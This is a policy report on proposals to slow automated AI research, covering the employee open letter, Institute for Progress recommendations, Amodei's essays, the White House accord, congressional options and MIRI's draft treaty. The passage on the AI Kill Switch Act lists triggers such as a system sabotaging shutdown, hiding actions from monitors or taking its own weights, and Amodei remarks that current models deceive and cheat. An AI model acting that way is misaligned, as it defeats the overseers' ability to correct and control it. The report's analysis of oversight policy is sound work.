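*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on Tuesday 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, consists of two paragraphs and a request. The signers write that AI could make the future much better but may not. They say the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may need a way to gain time, they write, but competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

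The *Pacing the Frontier* list had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In akrolsmir's saved copy of the list (2026), 267 signers are anonymous, and 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. The total passed 1,200 the next day and 1,300 by early August. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the senior signers.

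The signers made up about 10 per cent of employees at Anthropic, 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind, according to one count that Mowshowitz quotes, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

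### How close is automated AI research?

The letter contains no evidence for its claims, so Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) began *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* by looking for some. They divide AI research into two skills. Software engineering here means writing the code for experiments and training runs, and research taste is the ability to tell which experiments are worth running.

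The evidence is stronger for engineering than for taste. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, and the length of the tasks that models can finish has been doubling about every seven months. If that continues, and models can do a day's work now, then in two years they will be able to finish tasks that take a person about eleven days. On taste, Fist and his co-authors rely mainly on Anthropic's own studies. In one of them, Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97 per cent, against 23 per cent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The comparison group was small, and Anthropic sells the models it tested.

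A simple METR forecast predicts that AI will do more than 99 per cent of the tasks in AI research by 2032. Altman is aiming for a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. But it is unclear whether automation has sped up AI progress so far. Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models above the earlier trend, while the research group Epoch AI had seen no speed-up in its benchmarks by August 2026. Even full automation might only keep the present trend going, because compute could run short or each improvement could take more effort than the last. Skill in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might also not carry over to messier work.

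Fist and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports rapid progress towards automation. The case that it would be dangerous rests more on argument. If models improved much faster, attackers might learn to design a virus before a defence existed, and the systems that monitor AI models might not keep up. A company whose private models were far ahead of its public ones could also gain a great deal of economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. Fist and colleagues think these risks are plausible enough to prepare for, and complain that policymakers have little information besides open letters and the companies' private studies.

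### Thresholds first, then a shift of resources

The Institute for Progress proposes a two-part definition of "pacing", a term that could mean anything from a few audits to a near halt. Government and industry would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would then have incentives to move researchers and compute from that work to serving customers, building new applications, or researching how to make models safer and society better able to withstand attacks.

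The institute's rule would take effect only when someone crosses a threshold, whereas the compute cap that Larsen and Dean proposed in November would have started on a fixed date. A sceptic who believes the rule will never apply can therefore accept it. Buterin's list of alarming events had the same appeal. The institute also does not want to hold AI to its present speed. It gives a jump as large as Mythos every day as an example of what to avoid, which leaves room for progress much faster than today's.

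The report's sixth recommendation leaves the thresholds to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. After consulting developers, chip companies and outside evaluators, CAISI would write guidelines on how much human oversight automated research needs, what level of risk calls for a response, and how a company could shift its resources and stay in business. These are the hardest questions in the scheme. Because AI takes over research gradually, a threshold for a company is as hard to draw as a red line between states. A threshold set too high would also have no effect until it was too late to replace it.

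The institute's case for starting now is partly political. If a disaster came first, it expects frightened politicians to reach for cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres. In a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and his co-authors admit that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the costs, especially if the government regulates badly. They therefore looked for "low-regret" policies, which a government would be glad to have even if the danger never came. Each policy has to meet five criteria:

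1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little or brings clear benefits even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

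### What the 23 recommendations would do

| Area | Recommendations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | A federal law on incident reports and whistleblowers |
| Government expertise | 3 | At least $84 million a year for CAISI |
| Risk management | 1 | CAISI's guidelines and thresholds |
| Verification | 6 | A consortium to build monitoring technology |
| Resilience | 2 | Finding and repairing flaws in widely used software |
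| American lead over China | 7 | Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| International cooperation | 2 | Talks with China on shared guidelines |

None of these proposals would slow an American company by itself. The largest group would strengthen the American industry, and its aims include more electricity and easier permits for data centres.

The Institute for Progress points out that the strongest state transparency laws, in California and New York, would not have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. It supports parts of several bills in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. However, the institute would let companies decide whether to publish how much of their research AI does and how they divide their compute, the figures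 that would show whether a company was near a threshold. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would close part of this gap by requiring developers to report unreleased models that have shown they could substantially speed up AI research.

CAISI would need more people to make sense of such reports. The institute wants CAISI to have 184 staff, with some posted inside frontier developers to follow major research projects and the internal use of new models. It would also have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has recommended a similar budget of $50–100 million, so this is one of the few proposals in the report with obvious appeal to the administration.

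On verification, the report goes into more engineering detail than most policy papers. It describes four ways for one party to check how another uses its chips:

- Meters in a data centre record power use and similar signals, from which inspectors can infer what kind of work the chips are doing.
- Secure hardware in the chips confirms particular facts about how the owner has used them.
- Inspectors re-run a small sample of the work to see whether it matches what the owner declared.
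- An AI system that both sides trust examines the secret data, reports only whether the owner has broken the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

None of the four is mature, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work in the field. The institute therefore proposes an AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI would lead together with industry. The consortium would lend expensive hardware to researchers, pay prizes for solving well-defined problems and coordinate construction of a data centre that outsiders can fully verify.

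It would also run a contest in which each team gets a small cluster of chips and joins mock agreements on how to use it. Teams would win cash prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had done so. This is a sensible way to test equipment that a government would have strong reasons to defeat, although the teams would have far fewer resources than a national intelligence agency. The institute warns that without better verification, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", since inspectors who cannot tell dangerous from harmless work would have to shut down both.

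American and allied companies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China does, but the United States has only about ten times as much available to use as China. The Institute for Progress attributes this difference to four ways that China gets computing power from abroad: approved sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200, smuggling, foundries that may make chips for Chinese front companies, and cloud services that rent the best chips to Chinese developers. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its best model on Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. The institute wants Congress and the Commerce Department to stop all four.

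The Institute for Progress puts the current American lead at about eight months. An industry estimate suggests that preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one, would add another seven. The institute thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case, so tighter chip controls and other measures would have to add at least nine more months. Chip controls fit the institute's own criteria poorly because they would hold back ordinary Chinese uses of AI along with dangerous ones, and slow the spread of existing technology in a country of 1.4 billion people.

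The institute also recommends using the AI risk dialogue between the American and Chinese governments, planned for September 2026, to start work on common guidelines for automated AI research and to discuss which verification tools each side would accept. As precedent, it cites American and Chinese companies signing the same safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

### Amodei's essay

The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark soon wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 468* (2026), that the report's measures would give countries, and the United States in particular, more options as AI grew more powerful. Clark was not a neutral reader, since he had signed the letter. The American Enterprise Institute opposed pacing.

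In June, Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) called for regulation more like aviation safety, with compulsory tests and audits of frontier models and the power to block or reverse an unsafe release. Those measures would do little to limit how quickly a company improves models it doesn't release. On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for slower improvement in the models themselves.

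Amodei gave two reasons. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Epoch AI's benchmarks had not shown this in August, although Amodei can see models and research inside Anthropic that outsiders cannot. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could take over computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

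Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in much the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it. One possibility is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

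Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second step needs government help, partly because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law.

Amodei agrees with critics such as Maxwell Tabarrok that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. He compares looking for misalignment in the models of that time to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive and cheat, which gives researchers something to study. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

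Altman agreed the same day and promised to give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. OpenAI had already done some pacing of its own, which it could end whenever it liked. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that the company paused training on GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold while it added safeguards.

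### The White House accord

Trump had rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

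Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess it. An independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

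This is weaker than Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside the companies. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* promises independent assessments, but not employee-like access. The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

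This was still a change for the administration. Officials had distrusted many outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters try to do the most good they can and often favour slowing AI (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). A Quinnipiac poll had just found that more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI, and the midterm elections were five weeks away.

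On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the accord's first dates. Each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board committee's first review by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors have no date by which they must finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), so a company could meet the December deadline for outside scrutiny just by signing a contract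 with an auditor.

The table compares the accord with the institute's report and Amodei's September essay.

| | August report | September essay | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Government staff posted inside companies | Evaluators with employee-like access | An outside auditor that each company hires |
| Trigger for slowing down | Risk thresholds that CAISI would set | Limits on the rate of progress | None |
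| Who learns of problems | Government, and the public in some cases | Evaluators, who report incidents | A committee of the company's board |
| Legal force | Several new laws | Voluntary at Anthropic; asks governments to bind the rest | None |
| China | Tighter chip controls, plus talks | Tighter chip controls, plus talks | No commitment |

The accord and the report both include outside scrutiny but share little else. The accord lacks the thresholds and the shift of resources that make the institute's plan a form of pacing. The overlap on scrutiny does not show that officials drew on the report. Eastland notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators, and the four layers look much like the checks listed companies use for their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. Amodei's influence is more plausible,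 given his essay and his presence at the signing, though the terms he got were much weaker than those he had asked for.

Amodei said at the White House that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion". In November he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that Amodei offers five elements as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override the states.

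### Who would gain from a slower race

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market.

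The suspicion is reasonable, because established companies often benefit from regulation. They can afford lawyers and auditors that a new competitor cannot. An agreement between rivals to develop products more slowly also resembles a cartel. The support of Altman and Musk does not rule out self-interest, since all the leading companies might gain from such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit, and points to the sacrifices it has made for safety.

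The design of the rules offers a better answer. A yearly limit on how much each company may improve its models keeps the leader in front, while a ceiling that every company may reach, as in AI 2040, makes the leader wait for the others to catch up. The institute's criterion against concentrating power points towards a ceiling but does not guarantee one, because CAISI would write the thresholds with advice from the companies they cover. The accord does worse on this count because each company picks and presumably pays its own auditor, and an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

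### Is pacing enough?

ControlAI rejects pacing because it wants superintelligence prohibited. Nate Soares of MIRI made a similar complaint about the letter, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. Soares compared the signers to engineers who disagree over whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapse, but announce that it could greatly improve people's commutes when anyone else would close it. He also thought "security measures" would be useless against a system that had started to improve itself, and that the phrase makes the problem sound more ordinary than it is.

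Mowshowitz agrees that the letter understates the danger, but defends its vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures. People could sign it whether they expected a slowdown to be necessary next year or never. One OpenAI signer, Micah Carroll, wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. He could support the same request as colleagues who only wanted a contingency plan, because inspectors need to find and monitor chips under either policy.

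That is a good defence of the letter and of the institute's work on verification, but a weaker one of the rest of the plan. If OpenAI has its automated researcher by March 2028, CAISI will have had only about 19 months from the report's publication to hire staff, agree on thresholds and get them enforced, and the verification equipment may not be ready. The institute accepts that governments might need an agreement before then, and would have intelligence agencies do much of the checking. If Soares is right that nobody can make superintelligence safe with anything like current methods, an extra year or two will not save anyone unless governments use it to prepare a longer halt.

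### Whether pacing gives China the lead

Trump objected to a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei shares part of the concern. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would combine pacing with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against distillation.

On the institute's figures, if American developers worked at half speed and Chinese developers carried on as before, China would close an eight-month gap in 16 months. American AI would by then be eight months behind where it would otherwise have been. A gentler slowdown would use up the lead more slowly but would gain no more time in total. A country that slows down alone can delay its progress only by the length of its lead before it falls behind, so Amodei's extra year or two requires a longer American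 lead, a Chinese slowdown or both.

The AI Futures Project would say this is too pessimistic, since Chinese companies that copy American models would slow down too. How much they would slow is uncertain. The estimate that stopping distillation would add seven months to the lead suggests copying matters a lot, but it comes from the American industry, which has an interest in the answer.

A longer US lead may also make China less willing to cooperate. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The institute argues that a longer lead would give Washington more leverage in negotiations. It might, but Beijing could also build its own chips faster and wait to negotiate until it had caught up.

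## The Center for American Progress and a joint committee of Congress

Several of the Institute for Progress's recommendations need an act of Congress, and the White House accord is only voluntary. In November 2026, the month Democrats won both the House and the Senate, the Center for American Progress addressed who in Congress should write the law. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* recommends a joint select committee, a temporary body with members from both chambers. The committee would focus on automated AI research, which the think tank considers a threat serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

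This was a change of emphasis from 2024, when senators published a road map for AI policy and the think tank's president at the time, Patrick Gaspard, stressed the need for a federal privacy law in *Congress Must Go Beyond the AI Roadmap To Truly Protect Americans*. A privacy law passed two years late still protects people from then on, but a law on automated research may be of little use if a company has already started recursive self-improvement. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, cites growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027, the new Congress's first year.

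AI falls under too many committees for any of them to move quickly. The Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023) counted at least 10 hearings on AI in about four months, across eight committees and subcommittees. In the autumn of 2026 a homeland security subcommittee held the Senate's hearing on the Hugging Face attack, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned the head of Nvidia. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported that the bill to ban superintelligence went to the Oversight committee in the House but to Commerce in the Senate. A bill on automated research would touch on trade, defence and computer security, so several committee chairs could claim it without any of them having to make it a priority.

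### What a joint committee can do

How much a joint committee achieves depends on the powers Congress gives it. Most only study a subject and report on it. The main exception was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which from 1946 to 1977 could send bills on nuclear power and weapons to the floor of both chambers. It gave Congress expertise in a secret and technical field. But its members came to promote the industry they were supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it. An AI committee would run the same risk, because much of the expertise it needed would be inside the companies it was investigating.

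In 2011 Congress gave a joint select committee on the budget deficit even stronger powers. If a majority of its 12 members agreed on a plan, both chambers had to vote on it within weeks, with no amendments and no filibuster in the Senate. The committee's six Democrats and six Republicans never agreed on one, so Congress never used the procedure.

Congress can set up a joint committee by concurrent resolution, which the president does not sign. Trump could veto a bill the committee wrote, but he could not stop the committee from meeting, questioning witnesses and drafting the bill.

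### Baird's commission

A commission, by contrast, can include people from outside Congress and can only advise. Zoë Baird's *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) proposed one on 23 October. Baird, who used to advise President Biden's commerce secretary on technology, is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, so the think tank and one of its fellows recommended different bodies within weeks of each other.

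Baird's commission would bring together the congressional leaders of the committees on technology, commerce and national security, former officials, public interest groups, AI developers and independent experts. It would have six months to produce a first report on four questions:

1. What should the federal government do about AI, and what abilities does it have or urgently need to build?
2. What are developers and the businesses that use their models responsible for, and how should the government enforce it?
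3. How should companies, agencies and allied governments share information about risks?
4. Which international agreements are most urgent, including agreements with China?

She would not wait for the answers before taking some steps, such as placing independent reviewers inside AI companies.

Baird's argument rests on two precedents. After the Cold War, some in Congress thought the CIA had lost its purpose, but a commission proposed redirecting the intelligence agencies towards new threats such as international terrorism. Baird is right that this showed foresight. But the agencies still failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the example also shows that good advice may achieve little when nobody has to follow it.

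The other precedent is the response to those attacks. The Markle Foundation, which Baird then ran, convened a task force in April 2002 and within six months had a plan for intelligence agencies to share information with each other. Agencies began to adopt it before any law required them to. Congress created the official 9/11 Commission in November 2002, but it did not report until July 2004, and the main law followed that December, more than three years after the attacks.

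The fast part of that history depended on an administration that wanted the advice. Trump wants little regulation of AI, so a new commission would probably depend on the slow part, in which Congress turns findings into law. Even if the new Congress created a commission on its first day, 3 January 2027, the first report would not be due until July. A committee could save time because its members could vote for the bill they draft. A commission might reach agreement more easily, since most of its members would not be running for office. It would also include AI developers as members, while a committee could only call them as witnesses.

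### The fight over jurisdiction

Democrats were discussing a special committee before the Center for American Progress made its proposal. In early September, Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster met Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, to talk about a select committee on AI, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Senator Ruben Gallego was proposing one for the Senate.

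After the election, Senator John Hickenlooper pressed both candidates for Senate Democratic leader to create a select committee on AI, and withheld his endorsement while they considered it. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that one of them, Chris Van Hollen, wanted a joint committee because AI affects so many areas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Van Hollen lost to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and that Schumer has not taken a position.

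The main resistance comes from leaders of existing committees. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) describes the powers they stand to lose: a chair controls the agenda, decides which bills reach a vote and can usually issue subpoenas. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdiction. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, told reporters that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who will chair Finance, wanted to see the details first, and Bernie Sanders did not endorse the idea either.

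A select committee of the House alone would be the easiest version to create. The House can authorise one by majority vote in the rules package it adopts in January, according to the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). But House select committees usually cannot send bills to the floor. The existing one on China, on which Ro Khanna is the senior Democrat, investigates and makes recommendations. A joint committee with power to write laws would be more useful, but Republicans could filibuster the resolution to create it, and the chairs of existing committees would have more reason to oppose it.

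### Bills and proposals already in Congress

Congress had plenty of proposals. Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Qazinform's *U.S. lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch' legislation* lists ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the bill's backers.

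Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains how the act would work. It would cover systems that used more than $100 million of computing power in training, at cloud prices, if the company offers them to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The government could step in if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors, gained unauthorised access to its own weights, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell a company to reduce a model's computing power or disable one ability. The company would carry out the order itself, and inspectors could check that it had.

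On that description, the act leaves a large gap because it does not cover models that customers cannot access. A company could keep a model for internal use, and probably would if the model was automating its research. In addition, a kill switch works only while the system runs on machines that the developer controls.

Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working on a bipartisan bill about AI that helps people create nuclear or biological threats. It would require developers to work with government experts to test their models. Cruz said in September that he hoped the proposal would gain support, and he called the danger "scary stuff". He later said he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, though he didn't want a new committee to handle it. His interest matters because he has influence with Republicans who would never support Sanders. But the government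 would not necessarily learn from tests for help with weapons how much of a company's research AI was doing.

On 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Khanna went further and called for a federal agency for AI like those for nuclear energy and aviation. An agency could hire specialists and update technical rules without a new vote each time, but Congress would first have to create and fund it. By December he also wanted a treaty with China that included global pauses on AGI and recursive self-improvement, according to IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*. He argued for the treaty at an unofficial hearing where the witnesses included Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, and Janet Egan of the Institute for Progress. Khanna conceded that a comprehensive treaty would not happen soon with Trump in the White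 House.

Two House bills come closer to addressing the danger that the Center for American Progress singled out. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Rep. Whitesides, a Democrat, and Rep. Pat Harrigan, a Republican, would have the government track how much AI is helping to build its successors. Lau and colleagues report that Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Rep. Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, which include letting states keep AI laws stricter than the federal one. Congress remains divided on that issue.

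### The votes after the midterms

Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) gives Republicans at least 173, with three races undecided, and puts Democrats at 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Senators can filibuster an ordinary bill by prolonging debate until 60 of them vote to end it. If Trump vetoes the bill, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override him.

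| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democratic seats | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats win all three undecided races, they will need 28 House Republicans instead of 31.

Wiblin thinks 60 Senate votes are probably within reach, since Republicans such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have pushed for action on AI. But different bills would attract different Republicans, and a strict one might win Hawley's vote but lose Cruz's. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible alliances, one of progressives and populists who want to constrain AI development, and one of pragmatists in both parties who want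 to speed up adoption and strengthen the American lead.

Overriding a veto would be much harder. In September, Don Beyer, a Democrat, organised a House letter urging Congress to legislate, and only three Republicans signed it, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*. The same week, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". But he has said he favours kill switches, so he might sign a narrow bill on them.

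Congress also has ways around a veto. Wiblin suggests starting with measures that both parties already like, such as making companies protect their model weights from Chinese spies. Congress could also attach provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would suit such a bill. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a bipartisan House draft in June proposed $100 million a year for the center. Senators can question or block Trump's nominees for AI posts, and committees can make company staff answer under oath, for example about which models they are training and which safety tests they have not published. Wiblin doubts that this would be enough, because none of it would force companies to slow down.

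### Road maps and no law

The obvious objection to a new committee is that Congress has tried something similar twice. Schumer's bipartisan working group in the Senate produced the 2024 road map, and Hickenlooper now admits to "a perception that we haven't done anything". In the House, all 24 members of a bipartisan task force endorsed 14 bills. Beyer, a member, recalled in Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025) that some got through committee but none reached a vote of the full House. In *How Congress Dropped the Ball on AI Safety*, the Center for AI Policy found the word "catastrophic" only once in the task force's 273-page report, in a footnote.

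Unlike both groups, a joint select committee on automated AI research would have one urgent subject and members from both chambers. That should make it easier to agree on a single bill than on a list covering everything from privacy to jobs. But the House task force had bills that never got a vote, and a joint committee would have the same problem unless Congress guaranteed its bill a vote, as it did for the deficit committee in 2011. The leaders and chairs who would have to give up control over the agenda are now resisting or avoiding the idea. As of 4 December, lawmakers had not settled the core of a bill or decided whether to create a new Senate committee, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

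The committee could still be useful even if its bill had no chance of passing at first. Wiblin guesses that it will take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack to change Trump's mind or produce a majority large enough to override him. Congress might then act within weeks, and many of its members would never have worked on AI. He urges people to draft good legislation while there is time to think. A joint committee that started in January could have a bill ready, and members in both chambers who understood it.

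## The American ban bill and the draft treaty behind it

The Center for American Progress wanted a committee of Congress to work out what a law on advanced AI should contain, but other groups had already decided what they wanted. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that researches and campaigns on AI policy, published a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The statement would keep the ban in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead.

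The sentence does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met, so people with different aims could sign it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that it was only a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary, which suggests he would never want the ban lifted.

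The signers included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed alongside the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of seven former members of Congress from both parties, though signing a statement is much less politically risky than voting for a law. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signers as the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety.

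### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI described how such a prohibition might work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and stop research that advances towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI systems.

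The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades. It would stop development well short of superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues want to halt before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. The two powers would be the first members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement.

The draft forbids any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer needs the coalition's approval and has to accept monitoring, while smaller runs need neither.

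Suppose a university laboratory has 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that each does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The table compares what the laboratory could do with two models that companies have released.

| Training run | Operations | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory trains for two days | about 3 × 10²¹ | Allowed |
| The laboratory trains for a month | about 4 × 10²² | Needs approval and monitoring |
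| DeepSeek's R1 | about 4 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The laboratory would need almost two years of continuous training to reach the forbidden range, and about eight to match R1. Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they think a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. Negotiators could change both limits.

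### Chips, inspectors and forbidden research

The coalition would have to find the world's AI chips before it could limit their use. Scher and colleagues propose using sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, data on electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent (two standard servers, worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The inspection scheme in AI 2040 covers only companies with the equivalent of about 2,800 H100s or more.

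At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, mainly to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant hardware inside the chips could do much of this checking, which would permit more uses of the chips with fewer inspector visits.

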